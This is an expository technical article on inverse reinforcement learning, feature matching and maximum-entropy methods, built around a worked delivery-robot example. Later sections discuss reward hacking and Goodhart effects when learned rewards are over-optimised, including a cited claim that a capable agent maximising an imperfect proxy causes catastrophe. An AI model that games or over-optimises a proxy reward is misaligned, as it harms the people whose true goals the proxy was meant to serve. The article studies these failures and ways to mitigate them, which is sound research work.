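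Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general method from 1956 for minimising a function over a convex region. This explains both why the projection method works and why it is slow. Here the region is the set of feature expectations of all mixed policies, and the function is the squared distance to μ_E. Frank–Wolfe repeatedly finds the corner of the region that lies furthest in the direction of steepest improvement, then moves part of the way towards it. The gap μ_E − μ̄ is that direction, and finding the corner means solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The weights in the table are therefore search directions and should not be read as estimates of what the operator likes.

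Zahavy and colleagues speed up the search with "away steps", which reduce the probability of a policy already in the mixture when it worsens the match. In the example, such a step can directly reduce B's leftover share. With away steps, the number of rounds grows in proportion to log(1/ε), whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than 1/ε². Zahavy and colleagues also use a result by Syed, Bowling and Schapire to turn a mixed policy into an ordinary randomised one with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there.

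### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove one theorem about computation and another about data. Both assume k features between 0 and 1. According to the first, either algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof shows that, as long as the distance to μ_E is at least ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²). The distance can't exceed √k/(1−γ) at the start, so the number of rounds follows from counting how many such factors bring it down to ε.

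The second theorem covers the error from estimating μ_E. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy earns at least the expert's reward minus ε, for every reward that the weights can express, if the number of recorded trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof splits the tolerance as in the previous section and gives half of it to the estimate of μ_E. It then requires each of the k averages to lie within ε/(2√k) of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, limits the chance that a given average misses. Adding the bounds for all k averages gives the formula.

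Take the grid, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, and allow an error of 10, which is a tenth of the highest possible value of 100. For a failure probability of 0.05 the formula gives

m ≥ 128 / 0.1² · log(2,560) = 12,800 × 7.85 ≈ 100,000 trajectories

An error of 1 would take a hundred times as many. The proof of the first theorem gives a similarly discouraging number of rounds for the same grid, about 56,000, and each round requires solving an MDP with 16,384 states.

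### What happened in the experiments

In practice, the algorithms needed far less than this. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, each move has a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. Each of the 64 regions has a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so about six do in a typical run, and the expert follows the optimal policy. Averaged over 40 runs with μ_E known exactly, the two algorithms approached the expert's totals at similar speeds within the 30 rounds plotted. The projection method did slightly better, so its slow zigzag in the coin-toss example does not happen on every problem.

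In a separate comparison over 20 instances, the learner had to estimate μ_E from recorded trajectories and needed only a few to come close to the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng compared this with three simpler methods. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the recordings had covered and moved at random elsewhere. It needed many more recordings, because the first few miss most of the 16,384 cells. The other two chose actions based on how the expert had moved in each region. They learned faster at first but never reached the expert's level, because one rule for all 256 cells of a region is too crude.

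The gap between a few trajectories and 100,000 has several causes. The theorem covers the worst environment and the worst weights, and it requires accurate estimates of all 64 features, although about 58 of them earned no reward in a typical run. With six features, the same formula gives about 6,600 trajectories. The scoring also helped, because Abbeel and Ng reported the value of the best policy in the returned set, and a learner cannot identify that policy without the true reward. The learner also had the exact transition probabilities, which the simplest competitor did not use. The comparison therefore shows how much a learner gains from combining a few demonstrations with a correct model of the environment and a short list of features, but not that a few demonstrations are enough without these.

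The driving experiment used even less data, a single two-minute recording of 1,200 samples for each of the five styles. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and its driver can pick one of three lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features describe the car's position and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. Each search ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection. For three features, the table shows the demonstrator's average, the learned policy's average, and the collision weight that produced the learned policy.

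| Style | Collisions | Right lane | Off the road, right | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 / 0.0001 | 0.5983 / 0.6041 | 0.0658 / 0.0764 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 / 0.1332 | 0.4700 / 0.5759 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.7058 / 0.7447 | 0.2908 / 0.2554 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 / 0.0569 | 0.2908 / 0.2666 | 0.7058 / 0.7334 | 0.1079 |
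| Middle lane | 0.0600 / 0.0542 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | 0.0094 |

Most of the totals agree to within a few percentage points, and the learned policies reproduce both the careful and the destructive styles. The theorem does not guarantee this accuracy. For 15 features, one trajectory and a failure probability of 0.05, its error bound is 13.9, but the largest possible gap is below 3.9. A likely reason for the success is that the same situations come up many times in two minutes of highway driving, whereas the theorem treats the whole drive as a single observation.

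Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make sense, although their theory does not guarantee this. The signs of the collision weights fit the driving styles. In the middle-lane style, where the driver ignored other cars, the collision weight is tiny next to the weight of 0.8126 on the middle lane. The finer detail is less reliable. The "nice" driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights on the two lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The sign of a lane weight means nothing by itself, because the car is always in exactly one of five positions across the road. Only differences between lane weights can carry information, and the search does not guarantee that they do.

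### Maximum entropy: one answer out of many

Both algorithms leave two choices open. Many mixtures can match the expert's totals, and many weight vectors can appear on the way. Ziebart and colleagues close both gaps in their method of 2008. They look for a probability distribution over whole trajectories and ask it to match the expert's feature totals. Among all the distributions that do, they pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as the match allows. Write ξ for a trajectory, f(ξ) for its feature totals and p(ξ) for its probability. The problem is then

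maximise −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ), subject to Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = μ_E and Σ p(ξ) = 1

where the sums run over all trajectories. The standard way to solve a problem with constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the result to the quantity being maximised. Call the multipliers of the feature constraints θ. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) to zero gives, when actions have certain outcomes,

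p(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ξ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers thus play the part of reward weights, since a trajectory becomes more likely as θ·f(ξ) grows. It remains to find the θ that satisfies the constraints. Substituting the solution back in leaves what optimisers call the dual problem:

minimise log Z(θ) − θ·μ_E

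The derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to one multiplier is the average of the corresponding feature under p. The derivative of the whole expression is therefore that average minus the expert's total, which is zero exactly when the two are equal. The fitted weights minimize the expression, so they reproduce the expert's features. The expression is also the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so fitting θ by maximum likelihood is the same calculation as matching the features.

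Suppose the robot's operator takes A on 20% of deliveries, B on 60% and C on 20%, so that μ_E = (7.8, 2.4, 0). With θ = 0 the learner takes all four routes equally often, and its totals are (7.75, 2.5, 0). It saves slightly too little time and crosses slightly too much grass, so the first correction raises the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on grass. The weights settle at 0.405 for a minute and −0.203 for a metre of grass. The learner then takes A and C on 20% of deliveries each, and B and D on 30% each, which gives exactly (7.8, 2.4, 0). B and D have the same totals, so maximum entropy gives them equal shares, even though the operator never took D. The correction for ice is always zero, so the ice weight keeps its initial value.

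Ziebart and colleagues point out that their method inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. That guarantee applies to the randomised policy p, and it does not automatically carry over to a robot that re-uses the fitted weights to choose a route. The best routes under those weights are B and D, and a robot that always took one of them would have totals of (8, 2, 0) instead of (7.8, 2.4, 0).

Finite weights can't exactly match every operator's features. Matching the coin toss between A and C requires B and D to have a probability of zero, but exp(θ·f) is never zero. The fit keeps improving however far θ grows in the direction (−2, 1). An operator who always takes B causes the same problem, because A and C then need a probability of zero. Capping the size of the weights stops the growth but leaves a small mismatch in the features.

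If actions have uncertain outcomes, the entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximising trajectory entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Suppose a route F has the same totals as B, but traffic sends the robot at random down one of eight parallel lanes. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the robot choose F eight times as often as B, only because F leads to eight equally likely trajectories. The usual remedy is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the learner's own action choices in each state, so the robot chooses F and B equally often.

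The weights are still multipliers on the feature constraints, and the learner still alternates between computing the best randomised policy for the current weights and taking one step on the weights in the direction of the feature gap. Gleave and Toyer say the method is popular partly because it treats a poor action as a random mistake, and so gives some probability to every recorded demonstration, even one that is optimal only for a trivial reward. The method also works with large, noisy data sets. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their Pittsburgh taxi model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings.

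### Matching over a larger class of rewards

All of these methods need someone to write down the features. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, restate the problem in a way that loosens this requirement. Choose a class C of possible rewards, and score a policy by its worst shortfall against the expert over the class:

δ(π) = max over R in C of [ V_R(π_E) − V_R(π) ]

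where V_R is the value under the reward R. A policy with δ(π) ≤ 0 does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class. If C contains the weighted sums of known features with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, δ(π) is exactly the distance ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂. Feature matching is therefore the special case in which the learner guards against all linear rewards. Other classes give other algorithms, including the multiplicative-weights method of Syed and Schapire, which allows only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

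This restatement also suggests a way to search with less computation. Abbeel and Ng solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Ho and colleagues instead run the current policy, find the reward in the class under which it falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and improve the policy slightly under that reward before looking for the next one. They trained neural-network policies this way on control problems with more than 600 continuous input features. However, the procedure is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, which may not be the best match.

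A larger class protects the learner against omissions in the feature list. In the earlier example, if C also contains rewards that depend on the street, one of them penalises D for running past the school, so the learner has to take B as the operator does. In the extreme case, where C contains every bounded function of state and action, the learner must reproduce the expert's whole occupancy measure.

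Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) comes close to this extreme. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns more reward for pairs that the network classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the two. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying objective as a combination of a causal entropy bonus and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's occupancy measures. This divergence reflects how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

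This protection requires more data. With only a handful of recordings, a flexible discriminator can single out the exact state-action pairs the expert visited and mark everything else as wrong, including actions the expert would have been happy to take. Practitioners therefore penalise large or complicated rewards, which in effect shrinks the class of rewards again. The designer still has to decide which differences from the expert could matter, but now does so by choosing a network and a penalty. It is harder to tell which rewards the guarantee covers from these choices than from a list of features.

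### Recent methods

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) returns to feature matching without a discriminator, so it trains no separate reward to expose the difference between the policy and the expert. Successor features are the expected discounted feature totals that follow from taking a given action in a given state, so averaging them over the start distribution and the policy's first action gives μ. The method updates the policy to bring its successor features in line with the expert's. It also learns the features with a neural network, because a designer usually can't be sure that hand-written features can express the expert's reward. The original guarantee then applies to every reward that the learned features can express. The method still has to assume that the expert's reward is among them, because the demonstrations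 alone can't confirm it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid alternating between reward and policy. They fit a model of the expert's actions and use it to recover the values and then the reward, assuming that the expert is optimal apart from a controlled amount of randomness. In their own tests on simulated mazes and robot manipulation, this was two to three times as fast as the fastest competing methods in most settings. But the method never compares the learner's feature totals with the expert's, so the algebra of feature matching doesn't guarantee the performance of a learner that optimises the recovered reward. That performance depends on how accurate the reward is.

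Abbeel and Ng's formula implies that halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study maximum-entropy matching with linear rewards and n recorded trajectories. They prove that the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The weight error itself therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it also takes four times as many trajectories. They prove the same 1/n rate for the excess divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories, meaning the amount above the minimum that the reward class allows. They also prove that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

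Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis assumes a known environment, bounded weights and bounded feature totals, but the expert need not fit the model exactly. The robot's ice weight violates the most restrictive assumption, that every change to the weights alters the learner's behaviour. They say that the analysis still works after removing the directions in which a change to the weights has no effect on behaviour, and they count weight error in a direction only as far as it affects behaviour. For the robot, this gives a fast rate for the weights on minutes and grass, but no result for the weight on ice. They also note that, as in Abbeel and Ng's argument, the matching objective limits the learner's loss under a test reward in the assumed class, even if the learner's trajectories differ from the expert's.

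Zhou and colleagues do not assume that the environment is known. Their learner practises for K episodes and has N recorded trajectories, and they bound its error by a multiple of 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling both K and N therefore roughly halves this bound, even if the expert acts at random. The bound assumes that the functions the learner uses to estimate values can represent every intermediate result of the calculation, and that these functions and the rewards are not too complex.

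Their bound also measures error in an objective that penalises large rewards and, with strength τ, policies that stray from a reference policy. Zhou and colleagues state that the fast rate doesn't carry over to the plain gap in reward, without these penalties. For that gap, other researchers have proved that a randomly acting expert can make it necessary to quadruple the demonstrations.

The robot example shows the effect of the policy penalty. Suppose there is no reward penalty, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reference policy chooses among the four routes at random, and τ = 1. For an operator who always takes B, the most favourable reward is 1 on B and −1 on the other routes. Even with that reward, the learner takes B only 71% of the time, however many deliveries it has seen. With τ = 0.25 the maximum rises to 99.9%, but the part of the bound on practice episodes that depends on 1/τ becomes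 four times as large.

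## Can the recovered weights be optimised again, and harder than the demonstrator did?

Most of these methods produce weights along with a policy, and an engineer may well want to use those weights. Operators get tired, hurry and choose inconsistently, so a computer could perhaps pursue their aims more thoroughly. The engineer would give the recovered weights to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and deploy the policy with the highest score. Although the district, the depot and the effects of every action would stay the same, the feature-matching guarantee would no longer cover the robot.

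### One guarantee for the policy, another for the weights

The recovered weights do not appear in the bound that Abbeel and Ng proved, so a successful run can end with weights of almost any kind. Suppose the operator always takes B and the projection algorithm starts from A. The gap is (2, 2). Used as reward weights, it rewards the robot for crossing grass, and the best route is C. Adding C moves the running point to (7.2, 2.4), and the new gap, (0.8, −0.4), amounts to g = 0.5. B and D now tie for best. The algorithm adds B, the mixture becomes "always take B", and the gap falls to zero. This policy is perfect, but it is unclear which weights the engineer should keep. Optimising (2, 2) leads to C, optimising (0.8, −0.4) leads to B or D, and under (0, 0) all routes tie.

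Optimising again therefore needs a bound that contains the recovered weights. Write ŵ for them and w for the true ones, and let μ̂ be the feature expectations of a policy that is optimal under ŵ. Compared with any other policy, with feature expectations μ, the optimised policy loses

w·μ − w·μ̂ = (w − ŵ)·(μ − μ̂) − ŵ·(μ̂ − μ)

The last term is the margin by which the optimised policy wins under the recovered weights, and this margin is never negative. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

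loss ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖₂ · ‖μ − μ̂‖₂

Unlike a matched policy, an optimised one may end up far from the expert's. The error in the weights then has to be small, and demonstrations often can't ensure that. Only an error in the ice weight stays harmless, because the ice entry of μ − μ̂ is zero.

### Ties

An operator who always takes B is optimal for any g between 0.25 and 1. If a program returns g = 1, then A, B and D earn 6 each, and a planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may choose A. If the true g is 0.4, B earns 7.2 and A still earns 6, so the robot loses 1.2 on every delivery. Because the margin term in the formula is zero here, the loss is the full weight error of 0.6 per metre of grass times the 2 metres by which the routes differ. At the other end of the interval, g = 0.25 ties B with C. If the planner chooses C and the true g is 1, it earns 3 instead of the 6 it would earn with B.

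Ng and Russell's condition permits such ties. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver may even return a constant reward, under which every policy ties. One of their remedies is to choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and some policy known to be much worse.

That remedy excludes the constant reward but not every tie. If the poor policy picks a route at random and the weight on minutes is fixed at 1, the gap grows steadily with g, so the search ends at g = 1, where A ties with B. Kim and colleagues also suggest penalising rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, which favours weights in the interior of the permitted region. For the robot, B beats A by 2 − 2g and beats C by 4g − 1. The smaller of these margins is largest at g = 0.5, where both are 1. D still ties with B,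 but choosing it does no harm.

### Optimising harder than the operator

Now suppose roadworks close D, both during the recordings and afterwards, and the operator takes A on 10% of deliveries, B on 40% and C on 50%. Under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the ratio between two routes' frequencies equals the difference in their rewards, so

2w₁ + 2w₂ = log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39

w₁ + 4w₂ = log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22

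The solution is about (0.85, −0.16), so g ≈ 0.18. A learner that chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(θ·f) reproduces the operator's frequencies exactly.

The engineer, however, wants the robot to be more decisive, and so multiplies the fitted weights by a factor β before computing the probabilities. At β = 0 the robot ignores the fitted reward, at β = 1 it copies the operator, and as β grows it settles on the route with the highest fitted reward. The right-hand columns show the robot's true reward per delivery for three possible values of g.

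| β | A | B | C | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 | g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.13 | 6.60 | 6.07 |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 7.54 | 6.78 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 2% | 38% | 60% | 7.68 | 6.81 | 5.95 |
| 5 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 7.75 | 6.75 | 5.75 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.80 | 6.60 | 5.40 |

With three routes and two adjustable weights, the fitted reward always ranks the routes by how often the operator took them. Optimising it without limit therefore means always taking the operator's most frequent route, C. All three columns come from the same recordings and the same perfect fit, but the effect of optimising harder depends on g. If g is 0.2, C is the best route and optimising harder always helps. If g is 0.4, it helps a little and then hurts. If g is 0.6, C is the worst of the three, and the robot's earnings fall from 6.02 to 5.40, although B would earn 6.80.

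The recordings can't be used to determine how hard to optimise the recovered weights, because the fit does not separate the size of the operator's weights from their temperature (how randomly they choose). An operator with large weights and a high temperature can produce the same frequencies as one with small weights and a low temperature.

Keeping the robot close to the operator does not fully solve this. A common way to do so is to add a KL penalty, which grows as the learner's probabilities diverge from those of a reference policy. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, recalls that the optimal policy is then an exponential tilt of the reference policy, in which each probability is multiplied by exp(reward/τ), where τ is the penalty's strength. If the operator is the reference and the fitted reward is the target, the operator's preferences enter through both, and the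 result is the table's policy with β = 1 + 1/τ. Setting τ = 1 gives β = 2, and τ = 0.25 gives β = 5.

### A route the operator did not know

The robot may also find options that the operator never considered. Suppose D is open again, the operator always takes B, and the robot's map contains a shortcut across a park with totals (14, 14, 0). Call this shortcut F, reusing the letter of the earlier route with parallel lanes. If the engineer has settled on g = 0.3 from the four familiar routes, F earns 14 − 4.2 = 9.8 and B earns 7.4, so the robot takes the park. If the true g is 0.9, F earns 1.4 and B earns 6.2, a loss of 4.8 per delivery. This is larger than any loss among the old routes at that g, because F's totals are much further from B's, which magnifies the same error in the weights. A learner that matches features would never take F, because its totals differ from the operator's by 6 minutes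 and 12 metres.

F beats B whenever g is below 0.5. If the operator knew about F and still took B, g must lie between 0.5 and 1, and B is the best route for every value in that range. The engineer could then include F in the inference and never choose it. But if the operator had never heard of F and the true g were 0.3, F would be the better route, and assuming the operator knew about it would make the robot do 2.4 worse per delivery. The recordings look the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what the operator knew.

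*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar failure in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The simulated person plans at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward. A learner that assumes the person sees both rewards and occasionally makes random mistakes infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, because otherwise the person would have gone up.

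### When harder optimisation helps

Optimising harder than the expert did increases reward when the learner's model of the expert's errors is right. If the operator who takes A, B and C with frequencies of 10%, 40% and 50% chooses with probabilities proportional to the exponential of reward, then g is 0.18 and C is the best route. A robot that always takes C would get a reward of 7.89, compared with the operator's average of 7.60.

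Having too few recordings would do limited damage in this case. In 100 deliveries, B has about a 13% chance of turning up more often than C, which would make the robot settle on B. But B earns 7.63, only 0.26 less than C, so the robot would still do slightly better than the operator. Chance errors usually confuse routes that are nearly equal, unlike systematic errors, which can put the worst route first.

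The model need not be exactly right, either. If the operator takes better routes more often, by whatever formula, the most frequent route is the best one, and it is also the best under the fitted weights. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly shows that the exponential model is robust to many kinds of wrong assumption, meaning that the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies. The model of a perfectly optimal expert is robust to none, and no standard model is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor.

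However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild departures from the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In the robot example, suppose D was open all along and the operator ignored it out of habit. The model treats B and D as equally good routes that must share the 40%, so each looks half as popular as B did. The fitted weights become (0.16, 0.19), and the weight on grass turns positive. The operator behaves as before and only the list of options has changed, but a robot that optimises these weights would seek out grass.

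*Human irrationality* also measures how much a wrong model of human errors matters. It compares inference that uses the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes exponential noise, on random MDPs and in a driving environment. The loss from using the wrong model is much larger than the differences in how informative the various irrationalities are. The demonstrators were simulated, so the correct model was available, which it rarely is for a real operator.

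### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The g = 0.4 column of the table is an example of Goodhart's law, in which an imperfect measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise it hard enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens in MDPs. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Any reward is a linear function on this polytope, so it has one direction of steepest increase within the polytope. The projected angle between two rewards is the angle between these directions, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

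With D closed, the robot's polytope is a triangle with corners "always A", "always B" and "always C", and a policy's three probabilities give its position. Projecting a reward onto the triangle means subtracting the average of the three routes' rewards from each. After projection, the angle between the fitted and true rewards is about 2° if g is 0.2, 37° if g is 0.4 and 93° if g is 0.6.

Suppose the path starts in the middle of the triangle, where all routes are equally likely, and moves in the direction that raises the fitted reward fastest. The true reward also rises at first, as long as the projected angle is below 90°. At g = 0.4 it climbs from 6.60 to 6.88 by the time the path reaches the side between B and C, at 46% B and 54% C. The probability of A is then zero and can't fall further, so the path turns along the side towards C, and the true reward falls back to 6.60.

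Karwowski and colleagues show that such a turn can lower the true reward only if the angle between the true and fitted rewards is larger than the angle between the fitted reward and the perpendicular to the side. The second angle is about 7° here, so the true reward keeps rising at g = 0.2, where the first angle is 2°, and falls at g = 0.4. In larger problems the path hits one side after another. The second angle shrinks with each turn, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

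To see how common this is, they ran 30,400 experiments on gridworlds, cliff-walking tasks, and random and tree-shaped MDPs, with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random and blended them in varying proportions to make the proxy, the reward the learner optimises. They then raised the optimisation pressure step by step, by reducing either an entropy bonus or the randomness of the action choice. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak.

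That figure depends on the blend of proxies they chose, and it doesn't carry over to weights recovered from demonstrations. Unlike random blends, recovered weights have to explain an expert's behaviour, but they can still be wrong wherever the expert never went. The geometric explanation applies to both kinds of reward.

### Stopping early

If the engineer can limit the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward to some θ, Karwowski and colleagues can determine when to stop. Write J₁ for a policy's value under the proxy, η for its occupancy measure and ‖R₁‖ for the length of the projected proxy. Optimisation should end at the first step for which

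(J₁(next) − J₁(now)) / ‖η(next) − η(now)‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. When it drops below the right side, the step would lower at least one reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance only declines, as it does under steepest ascent, stopping there gives the best worst case along the path.

On the robot's triangle, the fitted reward rises along the side towards C at 13% of its initial rate, and 0.13 is the sine of 7°. The robot therefore stops at the side for any θ between 7° and 90°. At g = 0.4 it earns 6.88, more than the operator's 6.78. At g = 0.2 it earns 7.71, less than the 7.80 it would have earned by continuing to C. If the engineer sets θ = 5° and the true angle is 37°, the rule lets the robot continue to C and provides no protection.

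In the experiments the rule removed every drop, but the average loss of true reward was about 10% on the random MDPs, 20% on the trees, 30% on the plain gridworlds and 44% on the cliff tasks. The losses varied widely. The median loss on the random MDPs was only 0.1%, and in some runs early stopping increased the true reward. Still, the rule halts as soon as any permitted reward could fall, even if most others would rise, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

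Demonstrations can sometimes supply the limit on θ. If D is closed and the operator always takes B, the rewards at g = 0.25 and g = 1 are 120° apart. An engineer who picks weights at one end of the interval may therefore be wrong by more than 90°, and then even the first step of optimisation can reduce the true reward. The reward at g = 0.5 is within 60° of every possible reward. Its optimisation path runs from the middle of the triangle straight to the corner "always B" without turning along a side, so the rule allows the optimisation to finish, and the robot takes the operator's route.

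### A good fit followed by a high regret

Engineers who judge a learned reward by how well it predicts the demonstrations would give the robot's fitted weights a perfect mark. But if g is 0.6, the policy that optimises those weights has a regret of 1.4, since C earns 5.4 and B earns 6.8. Research on language models describes the same problem with rewards learned from people's comparisons between answers. A reward model can predict well on the answers people compared, but optimisation shifts the language model towards other answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy on the compared answers does not guarantee good behaviour on the others.

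Kim and colleagues show that more demonstrations may not help, because maximum-entropy fits tend to give higher rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. They built 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden portals and simulated 1 to 20 demonstrators who each knew a single portal, so adding demonstrators increased the number of portals known to at least one of them. Under the reward from a maximum-entropy fit, the truly optimal policy scored 0.564 below that reward's best policy with one demonstrator and 0.550 below it with twenty. This gap measures how much worse the truly optimal policy scores under the learned reward, which is different from regret. In the robot example, B scores only 0.22 below C under the fitted weights, but the regret is 1.4.

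Kim and colleagues' own method reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. For each demonstrator, it takes a declared upper limit on how far that person is from optimal, and it keeps only the rewards that respect every limit. Suppose our operator who splits choices 10%, 40% and 50% is at most 0.8 per delivery below the best route. Then g can't exceed 0.61. If a second operator always takes A and is at most 1 below the best, g must be at least 0.5. B is best for every value in between, although neither operator favours it. Fitting one maximum-entropy reward to equal numbers of recordings from the two operators would put A first, with a regret of 0.8 at g = 0.6. The method depends on the declared limits being true, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be available in practice.

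The harm from a wrong reward also depends on the optimiser. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses learners that make a single choice, like the robot at its depot, and gradually adjust the probability of choosing each option. If the reward is wrong only for options that start with a very low probability, the learner ends up close to where it would have with the true reward. A robot that begins by copying the operator and learns gradually might therefore hardly ever try F, while a planner that compares all routes picks it immediately. This protection fades with longer training, because the starting probability has to be exponentially small in the training time. Shang and colleagues also tested measures of reward accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. These usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain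 accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that some proxy improves on the present when optimised with limited capability. The g = 0.4 column shows this pattern on a small scale, with its best value at moderate pressure.

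Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, put a number on how far a learner can go. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The true gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

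where m is the new policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. With our operator as the reference and g = 0.4, r is 0.49. For "always C", χ² is 1 and m is 0.54, and the bound comes to −0.47 standard deviations, or −0.18 per delivery. This is exactly what the robot loses, since it earns 6.60 and the operator 6.78. At β = 2 the bound is +0.03, so a modest step beyond the operator is certain to help if the correlation is as assumed.

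The theorem covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation does not limit the reward of states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The operator never takes F, so a correlation measured on the old routes does not limit how much the robot could lose by taking it.

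## Can a learner safely outperform the demonstrator without knowing the weights?

A robot that optimises fitted weights may outperform the operator, but it may do worse if the weights are wrong. Matching the operator's feature totals avoids this risk but rules out any real gain over the operator. Paul Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital from his blog about controlling AI systems, that people can raise this limit by using AI systems while they demonstrate.

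If the demonstrations can't be improved, the learner needs other information. Syed and Schapire show that knowing which features are good and which are bad can be enough, even without knowing how much each one matters.

### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire count every feature so that more of it is better. For the robot, this means replacing metres of grass with minus metres of grass. None of the true weights is then negative, and dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1 without changing how policies rank. The learner looks for the mixed policy ψ that does best against the expert under the least favourable weights:

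v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)

This is a zero-sum game with value v*, in which the learner picks a policy and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make that policy do worst relative to the expert. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) is a weighted average of the learner's gains over the expert on the individual features. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain, so the learner has to make its smallest gain as large as possible.

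Take again the operator who tosses a fair coin between A and C, with average totals of 7.5 minutes and 3 metres of grass.

| Policy | Minutes saved | Metres of grass | Gain in minutes | Gain in grass avoided | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.9B + 0.1C | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixture 0.9B + 0.1C beats the operator by 0.6 under every non-negative weighting of the two features that sums to 1, and no policy can guarantee more. With a weight of 0.8 on minutes and 0.2 on avoided grass, the operator earns 5.4, A earns 4.8, and B and C both earn 6, so the largest possible gain is 0.6.

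With a saved minute worth 1, as before, the gain is 0.6(1 + g). At g = 0.5 this is 0.9, while B alone would gain 1. B alone is better whenever g is above 0.25, and the 10% of deliveries on C protect against a smaller g.

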